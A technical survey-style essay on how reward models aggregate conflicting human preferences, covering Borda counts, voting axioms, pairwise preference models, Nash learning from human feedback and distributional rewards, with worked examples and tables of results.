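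Xu and colleagues found that judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17 to 44 percent, compared with using one random order. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose strong position bias turned many averages into ties. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made it less sensitive to position but raised the number of non-transitive cases from 68 to 153. Perhaps the written reasoning introduces different criteria for different pairs, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

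### Does a model keep to one ordering?

If a model adopted one ordering for a whole conversation, its answers should become more consistent when it is shown its earlier choices. Song and colleagues gave 12 models a record of their ten latest choices, and their answers became less consistent. The average number of tables without a cycle fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions also mattered, with the Llama 2 13B base model passing the mixture test on anywhere from none to all 30 of its tables.

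This counts against the idea that these models settle on an ordering and keep to it. But the record changed from question to question, so the context differed between pairs. A model may also have been copying a pattern of letters instead of following its earlier preferences.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring consistency within a run separately from agreement between runs. A judge could have no cycles within any run but rank differently between runs, like Jim's adviser, who keeps to one ranking each day. A judge with a fixed cycle could still give the same final ranking every time. In the paper's tests of three models on decisions about homelessness services and emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles within runs, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs.

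## What does a single scalar reward learn from mixed annotators?

A scalar reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses roughly by their average win rate, known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two rankings match exactly if data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score. This holds regardless of why annotators disagree, even if their pooled preferences contain a cycle.

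The proof starts from the end of training. Once the average loss is as low as it can go, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response a, this condition is

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c),

where both sums run over all the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every other response once, and the right side is the number in the data. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every response's total, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

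Suppose a's score is no higher than b's. The model then predicts that a does no better than b against any third response and beats b at most half the time, so a's predicted total is no higher than b's. Because the predicted totals match the data, a's Borda count is also no higher than b's. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and a similar argument shows that equal Borda counts give equal scores.

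### The two cycles

In the three-rater cycle, each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other. Every Borda count is therefore 50 percent, so the reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its log loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model that reproduced the pooled rates exactly would have a loss of 0.637, and one that was also given the rater's identity could reach zero, because each rater always makes the same choice on a given pair.

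A flat reward is a reasonable summary of this population, since no response is better overall than the others. But it doesn't predict any individual's choices, and with a finite sample, chance will give one response a slightly higher reward.

In the example about citations, where a 40 percent minority strongly prefers more of them, the Borda counts are nearly equal:

| Response | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
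|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full citations) | 2.4 | 50.6% | 0.017 |
| 2 (a few) | 1.8 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 3 (none) | 1.2 | 49.4% | −0.017 |

The scalar reward ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, which is the minority's order. It predicts a 50.9 percent chance that response 1 beats response 3, but the true rate is 47.1 percent. The order also matches average utility, but only by coincidence. If everyone's utilities were 10 percent larger, the cycle would remain and response 1 would still have the highest average utility, but the Borda counts would reverse and put response 3 first.

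### When does Borda count match average utility?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average utility if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's utility. Under this condition, if response A has a higher average utility than response B, A does at least as well as B against every other response and beats B more than half the time, so its Borda count is higher.

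This condition fails when people disagree more about some responses than others. In the admissions chatbot example, suppose reading about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to each of the 20 percent of students who need it and −1 to each of the others. The grant response then has an average advantage of 1.2, but it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so the scalar reward ranks it lower.

The difference arises because each person contributes to a response's Borda count only the share of other responses they rank below it, however strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be a safeguard as well as a flaw, since a system that maximises average utility may cater to a few people with extreme preferences.

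Borda count can differ from average utility even when every majority agrees with the averages. They give this example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A beats B 60 percent of the time and beats C 60 percent of the time, while B beats C 90 percent of the time. There is no cycle, and A has by far the highest average utility, but the scalar reward ranks B first because B beats C by a large margin. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

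Annotators who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 35 percent and A would win. Social choice theorists have long known that Borda voting gives voters an incentive to misreport in this way.

### Could another method recover average utility?

No method can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved this for annotators who sometimes change their answer to the same comparison, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for annotators who never do, using only two responses. Suppose everybody in two populations gives A a utility of 0. In the first population, half the people give B a utility of 3 and the other half give it −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half give B a utility of 1 and the other half give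 it −3, for an average of −1. B wins half of its comparisons in both populations, so any algorithm that receives only comparisons must return the same ranking for both, which is wrong for at least one. Recording which annotator made each comparison wouldn't help, because people who always give the same answer never reveal how strongly they feel.

Annotators who don't always choose the same option reveal more about how strong their preferences are. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who picks A over B 99 percent of the time has a larger utility gap between the two than someone who picks A 60 percent of the time. But estimating that gap takes many comparisons from the same person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a developer can lose with only one comparison per person, assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person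 follows their own Bradley–Terry model.

The hardest case has a small minority that cares intensely about one response and a majority that very slightly prefers every other response. With the right group sizes, annotators split 50–50 on every pair, so the data don't show which response the minority values. Suppose people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99 percent of comparisons. When there are many responses, no method can then guarantee more than about 43 percent of the best possible average utility. For the scalar reward, the proven guarantee is about 18 percent. These are worst cases, and typical losses should be smaller. The 18 percent guarantee also requires that the developer draw the two responses in each comparison independently, and that the language model be free to produce only the top-scoring response.

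### The ranking depends on which pairs people judge

Gölz and colleagues show that if the developer draws both responses independently from a pool in which some are more common, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, where wins against common opponents count for more. In a cycle, this weighting can decide which response comes first. Suppose B makes up half the pool in the three-rater example, and A and C a quarter each. The weighted counts are then 54 percent for A, 50 for B and 46 for C, so A comes first because it beats the most common opponent. With the same annotator preferences, making A the common response would put C first, and making C common would put B first.

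Leaving out a pair is worse. If nobody compares A with C, the scores fit the other two rates perfectly but imply that A beats C 80 percent of the time, when A actually wins only 33 percent of the time. The log loss on the collected pairs would be 0.637, the lowest possible, so the fit would not reveal the problem.

Gölz and colleagues also describe a case where uneven sampling does harm because developers normally keep the trained language model close to its starting point. The following numbers fit their construction, with people again choosing a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99 percent of the time:

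- Five percent of people value B at 1 and the other two responses at 0.
- The other 95 percent value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0.
- C appears in the pool 100 times as often as A or B.

Almost all comparisons involving A or B are therefore against C. B beats C 5.9 percent of the time and A beats C 5.0 percent of the time, so B gets a higher score than A, even though A's average utility is four times B's. This wouldn't matter if the language model could switch to C, the best response. But if the model almost never produces C before training and must stay close to that starting point, training moves it from A to B.

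When the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, even the weighted Borda rule no longer applies, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss of average utility can be arbitrarily large. They note that Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes, deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

### Which voting axioms does a scalar reward satisfy?

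Social choice theorists judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain axioms. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- **Majority consistency:** a response that more than half of people rank first comes first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** a response that beats every other response by a majority comes first.
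- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majorities form a complete order, the ranking is that order.

With equal sampling and unrestricted scores, the scalar reward satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to a third response C also prefers A to C, so A's Borda count is higher. The scalar reward fails the other three axioms, and the table with utilities of 10, 3 and 2 is a counterexample to all three.

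Pareto optimality can also fail if the reward model isn't flexible enough. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. To illustrate its counterexample, suppose the features are length and accuracy. The larger of two groups values both equally, and the smaller group cares only about brevity. Three responses have (length, accuracy) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A reward based on length alone does this, so accuracy gets no weight.

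Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, which barely changes the fit. Suppose the copy of the last response is slightly shorter than the original but more accurate, and the gain in accuracy is larger than the loss in length. Both groups prefer the copy, but the reward model scores it lower than the original.

More flexible rewards can also violate Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They treat written principles as the voters, so a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. Better data can help. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality again if the differences between compared responses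 are equally large and point evenly in all directions of the feature space. It can still contradict the majority order.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) instead add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. They break any cycle of majority preferences by dropping enough of those preferences. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a developer can score new responses only with the linear part. In a test on real preferences, a version of the method designed for new responses violated the axioms 16 percent less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

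All this work assumes a fixed set of features. Developers often train the whole network, which should come closer to the unrestricted case. The counterexamples therefore show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are.

### Does one label per pair solve the problem?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing many axioms, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Each response's recorded win rate against a rival is then 0 or 100 percent, so its Borda count depends only on how many rivals it beats. A response that beats all its rivals in the labels must come first, and if the labels fit a single ranking, the scores reproduce it. This theorem requires a label for every pair.

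This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. In the earlier table with utilities of 10, 3 and 2, 60 percent of people prefer A to each alternative. If a different random annotator judges each pair, A beats both rivals only 36 percent of the time, B beats both of its rivals equally often, and the labels form a cycle 24 percent of the time. A reward model also infers preference rates from similar prompts and responses, so its scores partly follow the Borda count anyway.

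Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority's choice. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by a majority, and satisfy all four axioms if the reward is unrestricted and every annotator ranks every response. In the table, A would correctly come first. But in both running examples of a cycle, each response beats exactly one rival, so all the responses get the same reward. Majority labels also discard minority preferences, so the grant response would go from winning 20 percent of comparisons to winning none.

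### Do richer representations make cycles worse?

A reward model can give two responses different scores only if its internal representation distinguishes them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the excess log loss, the loss above that of a model that predicts the exact pooled rates, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the representation captures but no set of scores can reproduce.

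In the three-rater cycle, a representation that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057. If the representation doesn't distinguish A from C, their win rates against B average 50 percent, and the cycle disappears. The agreement cost falls to zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057, so the total stays the same.

The paper argues that richer representations can make a reward model worse overall, and in its experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. However, the theory assumes that each richer representation keeps all the distinctions of the simpler one, so a perfectly fitted reward could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well as one fitted on the simpler representation. Any increase in the total must come from imperfect fitting, for example from limited data or incomplete training,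 and not from the cycles alone.

### Is a scalar compromise good enough?

One defence of scalar rewards is that cycles are too rare or too weak to matter, which is largely right for predicting pooled choices. The paper on representations proves a lower bound on the agreement a scalar reward loses, and this bound grows with the frequency of cycles and roughly with the square of their margins. The cycle in the citation example has margins of only 3 to 4 percentage points and adds about 0.003 to the log loss, compared with 0.057 for the three raters. Cycles are also uncommon in large groups, and a developer who must give every user the same response has to compromise anyway.

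But the most serious errors described above can occur without a cycle. The grant example has only two responses and a perfect fit, yet the scalar reward gives the higher score to the response with lower average utility. A developer who checked only the rate of cycles and the fit would miss this error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a cost of this kind with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of the HH-RLHF dataset. They trained three ordinary scalar reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on harmless prompts:

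| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A scalar reward could in principle favour refusals on dangerous prompts and helpful answers everywhere else. A model trained on the pooled labels doesn't learn this rule because the labels don't record which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so the prompts no longer revealed which criterion was used. In the original dataset the prompts usually do reveal it, so the experiment probably overstates the problem for that dataset.

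## What does a pairwise preference model capture, and what does it miss?

A pairwise preference model can reproduce a cycle because it doesn't derive each comparison from two separate scores. The simplest kind takes both responses as input together. Zhang and colleagues point out that its output depends on which response comes first, even if the developer shuffles the order during training, and that it is slow because it needs a separate run of the network for every pair. Their General Preference Model avoids both problems.

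### A cycle made of vectors

The General Preference Model runs the network once per response and gives each response a short list of numbers, or vector, instead of one score. In the smallest version, response i has two coordinates, a_i and b_i. The score for a pair is

s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j,

and i beats j with probability σ(s(i, j)). Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to 100 percent and the order of presentation can't matter.

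To represent the three-rater cycle, we can space the responses evenly around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The scores are then

- s(A, B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(B, C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(C, A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next 70 percent of the time. The model also multiplies the scores by a scale computed from the prompt, and a scale of 0.8 lowers that rate to about two-thirds. For vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the angle from i to j, so a response beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it more often than not. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every response has the same second coordinate. If that coordinate is 1, the score is the difference between the first coordinates, a_i − a_j.

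With longer vectors, the model adds up the scores from several pairs of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates it can match any table of rates strictly between 0 and 100 percent, including cycles too strong for any mixture of rankings to produce. A perfect fit therefore isn't evidence about where a cycle came from. Scoring all 4,950 pairs of 100 responses takes 100 runs of the network, plus a few multiplications per pair. The mathematics predates language models, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to a generalisation of expected utility theory that permits cyclic preferences.

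*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that two coordinates can't represent a three-response cycle and a fourth response that beats all of its members. With two coordinates, a response beats only those within half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. Four coordinates are enough, because two can represent the cycle and the other two can place the fourth response above it. The paper also argues that no fixed number of coordinates can guarantee that such a response can be added, but its proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. Training can produce other vectors, and the paper's own four-coordinate construction works for a cycle of any length.

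The paper's remedy is a hybrid that adds an ordinary scalar reward to the vector score:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + (vector score of i against j).

In principle, the reward captures each response's average strength and the vectors capture the rest. In the citation example, a 40 percent minority strongly prefers more citations. The reward part matches the nearly equal scores that a scalar model learns, and the vector part contributes 0.15 to every link of the cycle.

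A trained hybrid doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic preferences. The separation requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The vectors therefore captured part of the ranking too, and their contribution can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Where the test cycles came from

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four sets of cyclic preferences, each with between 216 and 363 examples. It predicted every preference correctly. A scalar reward model predicted between 61.6 and 62.9 percent correctly in three sets and 50 percent in the other. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three links in a cycle right, so the highest possible score was 66.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe the scalar model's results as similar to random guessing, but in three sets they were close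 to that maximum.

No annotator expressed these cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues constructed them from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses such that A had a higher rating than B on one criterion, B a higher rating than C on another, and so on round the cycle. They then labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. One prompt in the paper, about an arts centre in Mississippi, has ratings that allow this:

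| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness and C beats A on helpfulness. But C has a higher rating than B on the other three criteria, and the averages rank the responses C, A, B.

The criterion changes from pair to pair, so these cycles come from pair-dependent context. A scalar reward model that also received the criterion as input could fit every label, because the ratings for each criterion are already consistent scores. The experiment shows that vectors can represent a cycle when the criterion is missing from the data. It isn't evidence that annotators have cyclic preferences, or that a pairwise model is the best way to handle such data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds its synthetic cycles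 in the same way, so the same objection applies.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and use the arts centre example to argue that cycles can occur without any change of criterion. They say some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These evaluators are hypothetical, and even if they existed, a cycle produced by different people making different comparisons would be an example of hidden annotator context.

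### Do the gains on ordinary benchmarks come from cycles?

A stronger argument for pairwise models would be better predictions on data that nobody designed to be cyclic. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with a scalar one on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later retrained both models on the same data and also tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best result among the vector lengths tried:

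| Test | Base model | Scalar | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, original | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, retrained | Gemma 2B | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| RewardBench, original | Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench, retrained | Llama 8B | 90.5% | 91.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% |

The largest gain, 7.4 points, fell to 1.2 after retraining, mostly because the retrained scalar model did much better than the original. On the harder benchmark, the gap was half a point for the smaller base model and zero for the larger.

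Any remaining gain can't come from representing cycles. Each question has an answer key that ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, so a scalar reward could get every question right by scoring correct responses higher. The vectors may help for other reasons, such as the prompt-dependent scale that comes with them or the extra parameters they give the model.

The hybrid beat both on RewardBench 2, leading the better alternative by 1.2 points with the smaller base model and 0.9 with the larger. Removing one design feature at a time, such as the limit on the size of the scalar reward, changed its average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so gains of this size could easily depend on such details. The paper emphasizes the hybrid's lead on questions with several correct answers, but with each base model its lead over the better alternative there is about one percentage point, or one question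 out of 102.

Results for the language models trained on these preferences are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Training with the General Preference Model gave a higher raw win rate than training with a scalar reward in all 12 comparisons. It also gave longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969. After the benchmark's correction for length, the scalar reward was ahead in all four comparisons at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the General Preference Model may reward comprehensive answers more, but the evaluator may just score longer answers higher. In the later experiments, the General Preference Model was ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points after the correction.

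A policy can exploit a pairwise model's errors as easily as a scalar reward model's. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* adds a monitor that reweights the vector's dimensions during training to suppress this.

### What should the language model do with a cycle?

A model of pairwise preferences doesn't tell a developer which response to produce. If one response beats all the others, it is an obvious target, but in a cycle every response loses to another. Munos and colleagues propose a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two language models. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a random annotator prefers its response. The goal is the policy π (a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random) with the best result against its most dangerous opponent π′:

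π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50 percent. The Nash policy guarantees at least 50 percent against any opponent.

For a cycle of three responses, we can find it by hand. Let m_AB be A's margin over B, meaning A's win rate minus B's, and let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of producing each response. An opponent who always plays A gains on B and loses to C, and these must cancel out:

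p_B m_AB = p_C m_CA.

Applying the same condition to B and C shows that each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the three-rater cycle, all margins are equal, so the Nash policy picks each response a third of the time. In the citation example, full citations beat a few citations by 8.5 points, a few beat none by 8.5, and none beats full by 5.9. The policy therefore picks full citations 37 percent of the time, a few 26 percent and none 37 percent.

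Munos and colleagues argue that such a policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population. In the citation example, making everyone's preferences 10 percent stronger changes the scalar reward's first choice from full citations to no citations, but only shifts the Nash probabilities to 32, 36 and 32 percent. The pairwise model also depends less on how often each pair is sampled, because the correct prediction for a pair is that pair's own preference rate.

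The Nash policy can still be very sensitive to errors in the pairwise model when margins are small. If the model predicted that a response with no citations beats one with full citations 49.9 percent of the time, instead of the actual 52.9 percent, the cycle would vanish from its predictions and the policy would always pick full citations.

In Nash-MD, the main algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, the current language model generates one response and a blend of the current and starting models generates the other. The reward is the pairwise model's estimate of the probability that the first response wins. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, so training only approximates the original game's Nash policy by targeting that of a slightly different game. Munos and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches this target in a simplified setting where training can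 adjust each response's probability separately. Older methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies reaches the target, and using that average would require storing many copies of a large model.

Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds of winning as the payoff instead of the win rate. The resulting policy is no longer guaranteed to win half the time, but for close contests like the citation example, the two payoffs give nearly identical policies.

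### Maximal lotteries and their guarantees

Voting theorists call the Nash policy a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that it suits language models because it always picks a response that beats every other if one exists, and randomizes only when there is none. More generally, it picks only from the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group.

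Adding an exact copy of one option also leaves the other options' probabilities in a maximal lottery unchanged. If we add a copy of B to the three-rater cycle, the scalar reward puts A first, because A now has two opponents that it usually beats. The maximal lottery still gives A and C a probability of one third each, and the two copies of B share the remaining third.

This protection does not extend to near-duplicates, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. For example, suppose A beats B 50.1 percent of the time, so the lottery always picks A. We then add a lightly edited version of A that beats the original 50.1 percent of the time but loses to B by the same margin. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to a third. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so this weakness probably matters more for them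 than for elections.

The Nash policy also has the best worst-case guarantee of average utility that any method can achieve from one anonymous comparison per person, up to terms that become negligible as people grow more decisive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports the proof, which is by Gölz and colleagues. The result also holds when the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model, if we compare it only with policies that move no further.

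The Nash policy doesn't always do better. In the citation example, its average utility is 1.8, while always giving full citations, which maximizes the scalar reward, would achieve 2.4.

### Does the Nash policy protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, the Nash policy mixes several responses if and only if no response beats all the others. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, because fully optimising a scalar reward normally leads to a single response. But mixing requires a cycle, and a minority preference can exist without one. In the admissions example, the Nash policy never mentions the Pell Grant, although 20 percent of students want to hear about it.

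Even within a cycle, the probabilities don't follow the sizes of the groups. Suppose the three raters' rankings belong to groups of 45, 40 and 15 percent, as in an earlier example:

| Response | First choice of | Last choice of | Borda count | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 40% | 37.5% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 45% | 47.5% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 15% | 65% | 20% |

The Nash policy usually picks B, which 45 percent of people like least, because the margin between C and A is large. The scalar reward is highest for C, which more people rank first and fewer rank last than any other option. C looks like the better compromise between the three groups, although a developer who cares most about majority comparisons could defend choosing B, which beats C by 55 percent to 45.

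Changing the payoff doesn't fully solve this. A developer might want the language model to match the population, for example by giving an answer 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of people prefer it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose payoffs are functions of the pairwise preference rates. It proves that no smooth and learnable function can guarantee a unique Nash policy that matches such a target, even if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Other payoffs can still lead the model to pick a response that beats all others, if there is one, and the paper gives the exact conditions for this.

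### What is missing from the pooled rates?

A pairwise model can match the pooled rates of the three-rater cycle perfectly, but it doesn't represent which rater holds which ranking. Under the Nash policy, each rater gets their favourite response a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. With a reward that also took the rater's identity as input, a policy could give all three their favourite every time.

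The same rates could also come from people who all share one cyclic preference and sometimes give answers that contradict it. Then knowing who was asking wouldn't help choose a response, and mixing the responses would be a reasonable policy for each person.

Letting the user choose among several answers would help, but only if the answers cover different raters' favourites. Three independent draws from the Nash policy include a given rater's favourite 70 percent of the time, while showing A, B and C together always includes it. Where a majority winner exists, every draw from the Nash policy is that same response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy designed to offer k answers together can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), or 75 percent with three answers, and that repeated sampling from the Nash policy does not achieve this.

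The best defence of pairwise models is that developers often can't use information about individuals. A public notice has to be the same for every reader, and a chatbot must answer a new user before it knows anything about them. Many datasets also lack annotator identities. In these situations, pooled preference rates may be all a developer needs, especially if the aim is a response that no majority would replace with another. The Nash policy is a principled choice for that aim.

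But even when everybody must receive the same response, pooled rates don't measure how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Each wins 50 percent of the time, as it would if everybody were indifferent between them. A developer who wanted to avoid the divisive response couldn't use the pairwise model to identify it.

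## What does a distribution over rewards capture?

Distributional reward models try to identify divisive responses by giving each response a range of possible rewards instead of one. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the range covers the values a response would receive as the hidden context varies, for example from one annotator to the next. Unlike uncertainty caused by a shortage of data, this variation would remain even with unlimited data.

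They tried two kinds of distribution. The Gaussian version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, which together describe a bell curve. To predict a comparison, it assumes that each response draws a reward from its own curve and that the larger reward wins:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, A wins 76 percent of the time. If A's standard deviation rises to 3, A wins only 62 percent of the time.

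The categorical version fixes ten evenly spaced reward values and outputs a probability p for each:

P(A beats B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i(A) p_j(B) w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if value i is larger than value j, 1/2 if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. In both versions, the loss for a label favouring A is −log P(A beats B). The categorical version also gets a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, which makes training more stable.

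To summarise how much hidden context matters in a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the variation in reward that the visible text explains:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

If three responses have mean scores of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, r² is 0.67/1.67, or 0.4. A low r² doesn't indicate a cycle. It is zero in the three-rater example, because every response averages 5, but it is also zero for two equal groups with exactly opposite scores, whose pooled preferences are all ties.

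### Bell curves

The Gaussian version can't produce a cycle, because A beats B more than half the time exactly when A's mean is higher, and means can always be ranked. It can still break strong stochastic transitivity, because a wide spread pulls a response's win rates towards 50 percent. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 76 percent of the time, but A beats C only 69 percent of the time.

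This flexibility can correct one of the scalar reward's errors. In the earlier table with utilities of 10, 3 and 2, a scalar reward ranks B first. A Gaussian model can match all three preference rates to within half a point if A has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 100, B has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then ranks A first, as do the majorities and the average utilities.

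A distribution over rewards can't correct the error in the admissions example. The response about the Pell Grant wins 20 percent of the time, so the model has to give it a lower mean than the other response, even though its average utility is higher. The win rate alone also doesn't determine the spreads, since a lopsided result could come from distant means with wide spreads or closer means with narrow ones. With only two responses per prompt, the model has to infer the spreads from similar comparisons on other prompts.

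### Intransitive dice

The categorical version can produce a cycle, for the same reason that some sets of dice do. Bradley Efron invented a well-known set of four in the 1960s:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A categorical reward works like a die with ten values, some more likely than others, and comparing two rewards is like rolling two such dice.

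*Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013) traces the effect, which predates the dice, to a short 1959 note by Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła, and credits Martin Gardner's 1970 column with introducing the dice to a wider public. According to *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (Lebedev, 2024), the effect was first applied to the strength of iron bars. Bars from factory A could usually outlast bars from factory B, B's could usually outlast C's, and C's could usually outlast A's.

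Cycles of this kind have a lower limit than the two-thirds that applies to mixtures of rankings. If three responses draw their rewards independently, the lowest rate in a cycle can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or 61.8 percent. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, credit several papers from the 1960s, including Trybuła's and Usiskin's, with working out such limits. The figure follows from a condition that Trybuła proved. Let x be the lowest rate in the cycle, and y and z the other two. Independent distributions can produce these rates if and only if

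x + yz ≤ 1.

Since y and z are at least as large as x, x + x² can't exceed 1, so x is at most about 0.618. Lebedev gives an example that reaches this limit. With the labels adapted to responses, A is worth 3 with probability 0.618 and 0 otherwise, B is always worth 2, and C is worth 1 with probability 0.618 and 4 otherwise.

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand also calculated how often three randomly drawn rates satisfy Trybuła's conditions. Combined with the earlier figures for mixtures of rankings, their result means that independent distributions can produce only 54 percent of the three-response cycles that mixtures can. The gap widens for longer cycles. Usiskin found that with independent responses, the lowest rate in a cycle never exceeds 75 percent, however long the cycle. With ten responses, the lowest rate can be at most 73.2 percent, compared with 90 percent for a mixture of rankings.

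### What happens to the three raters?

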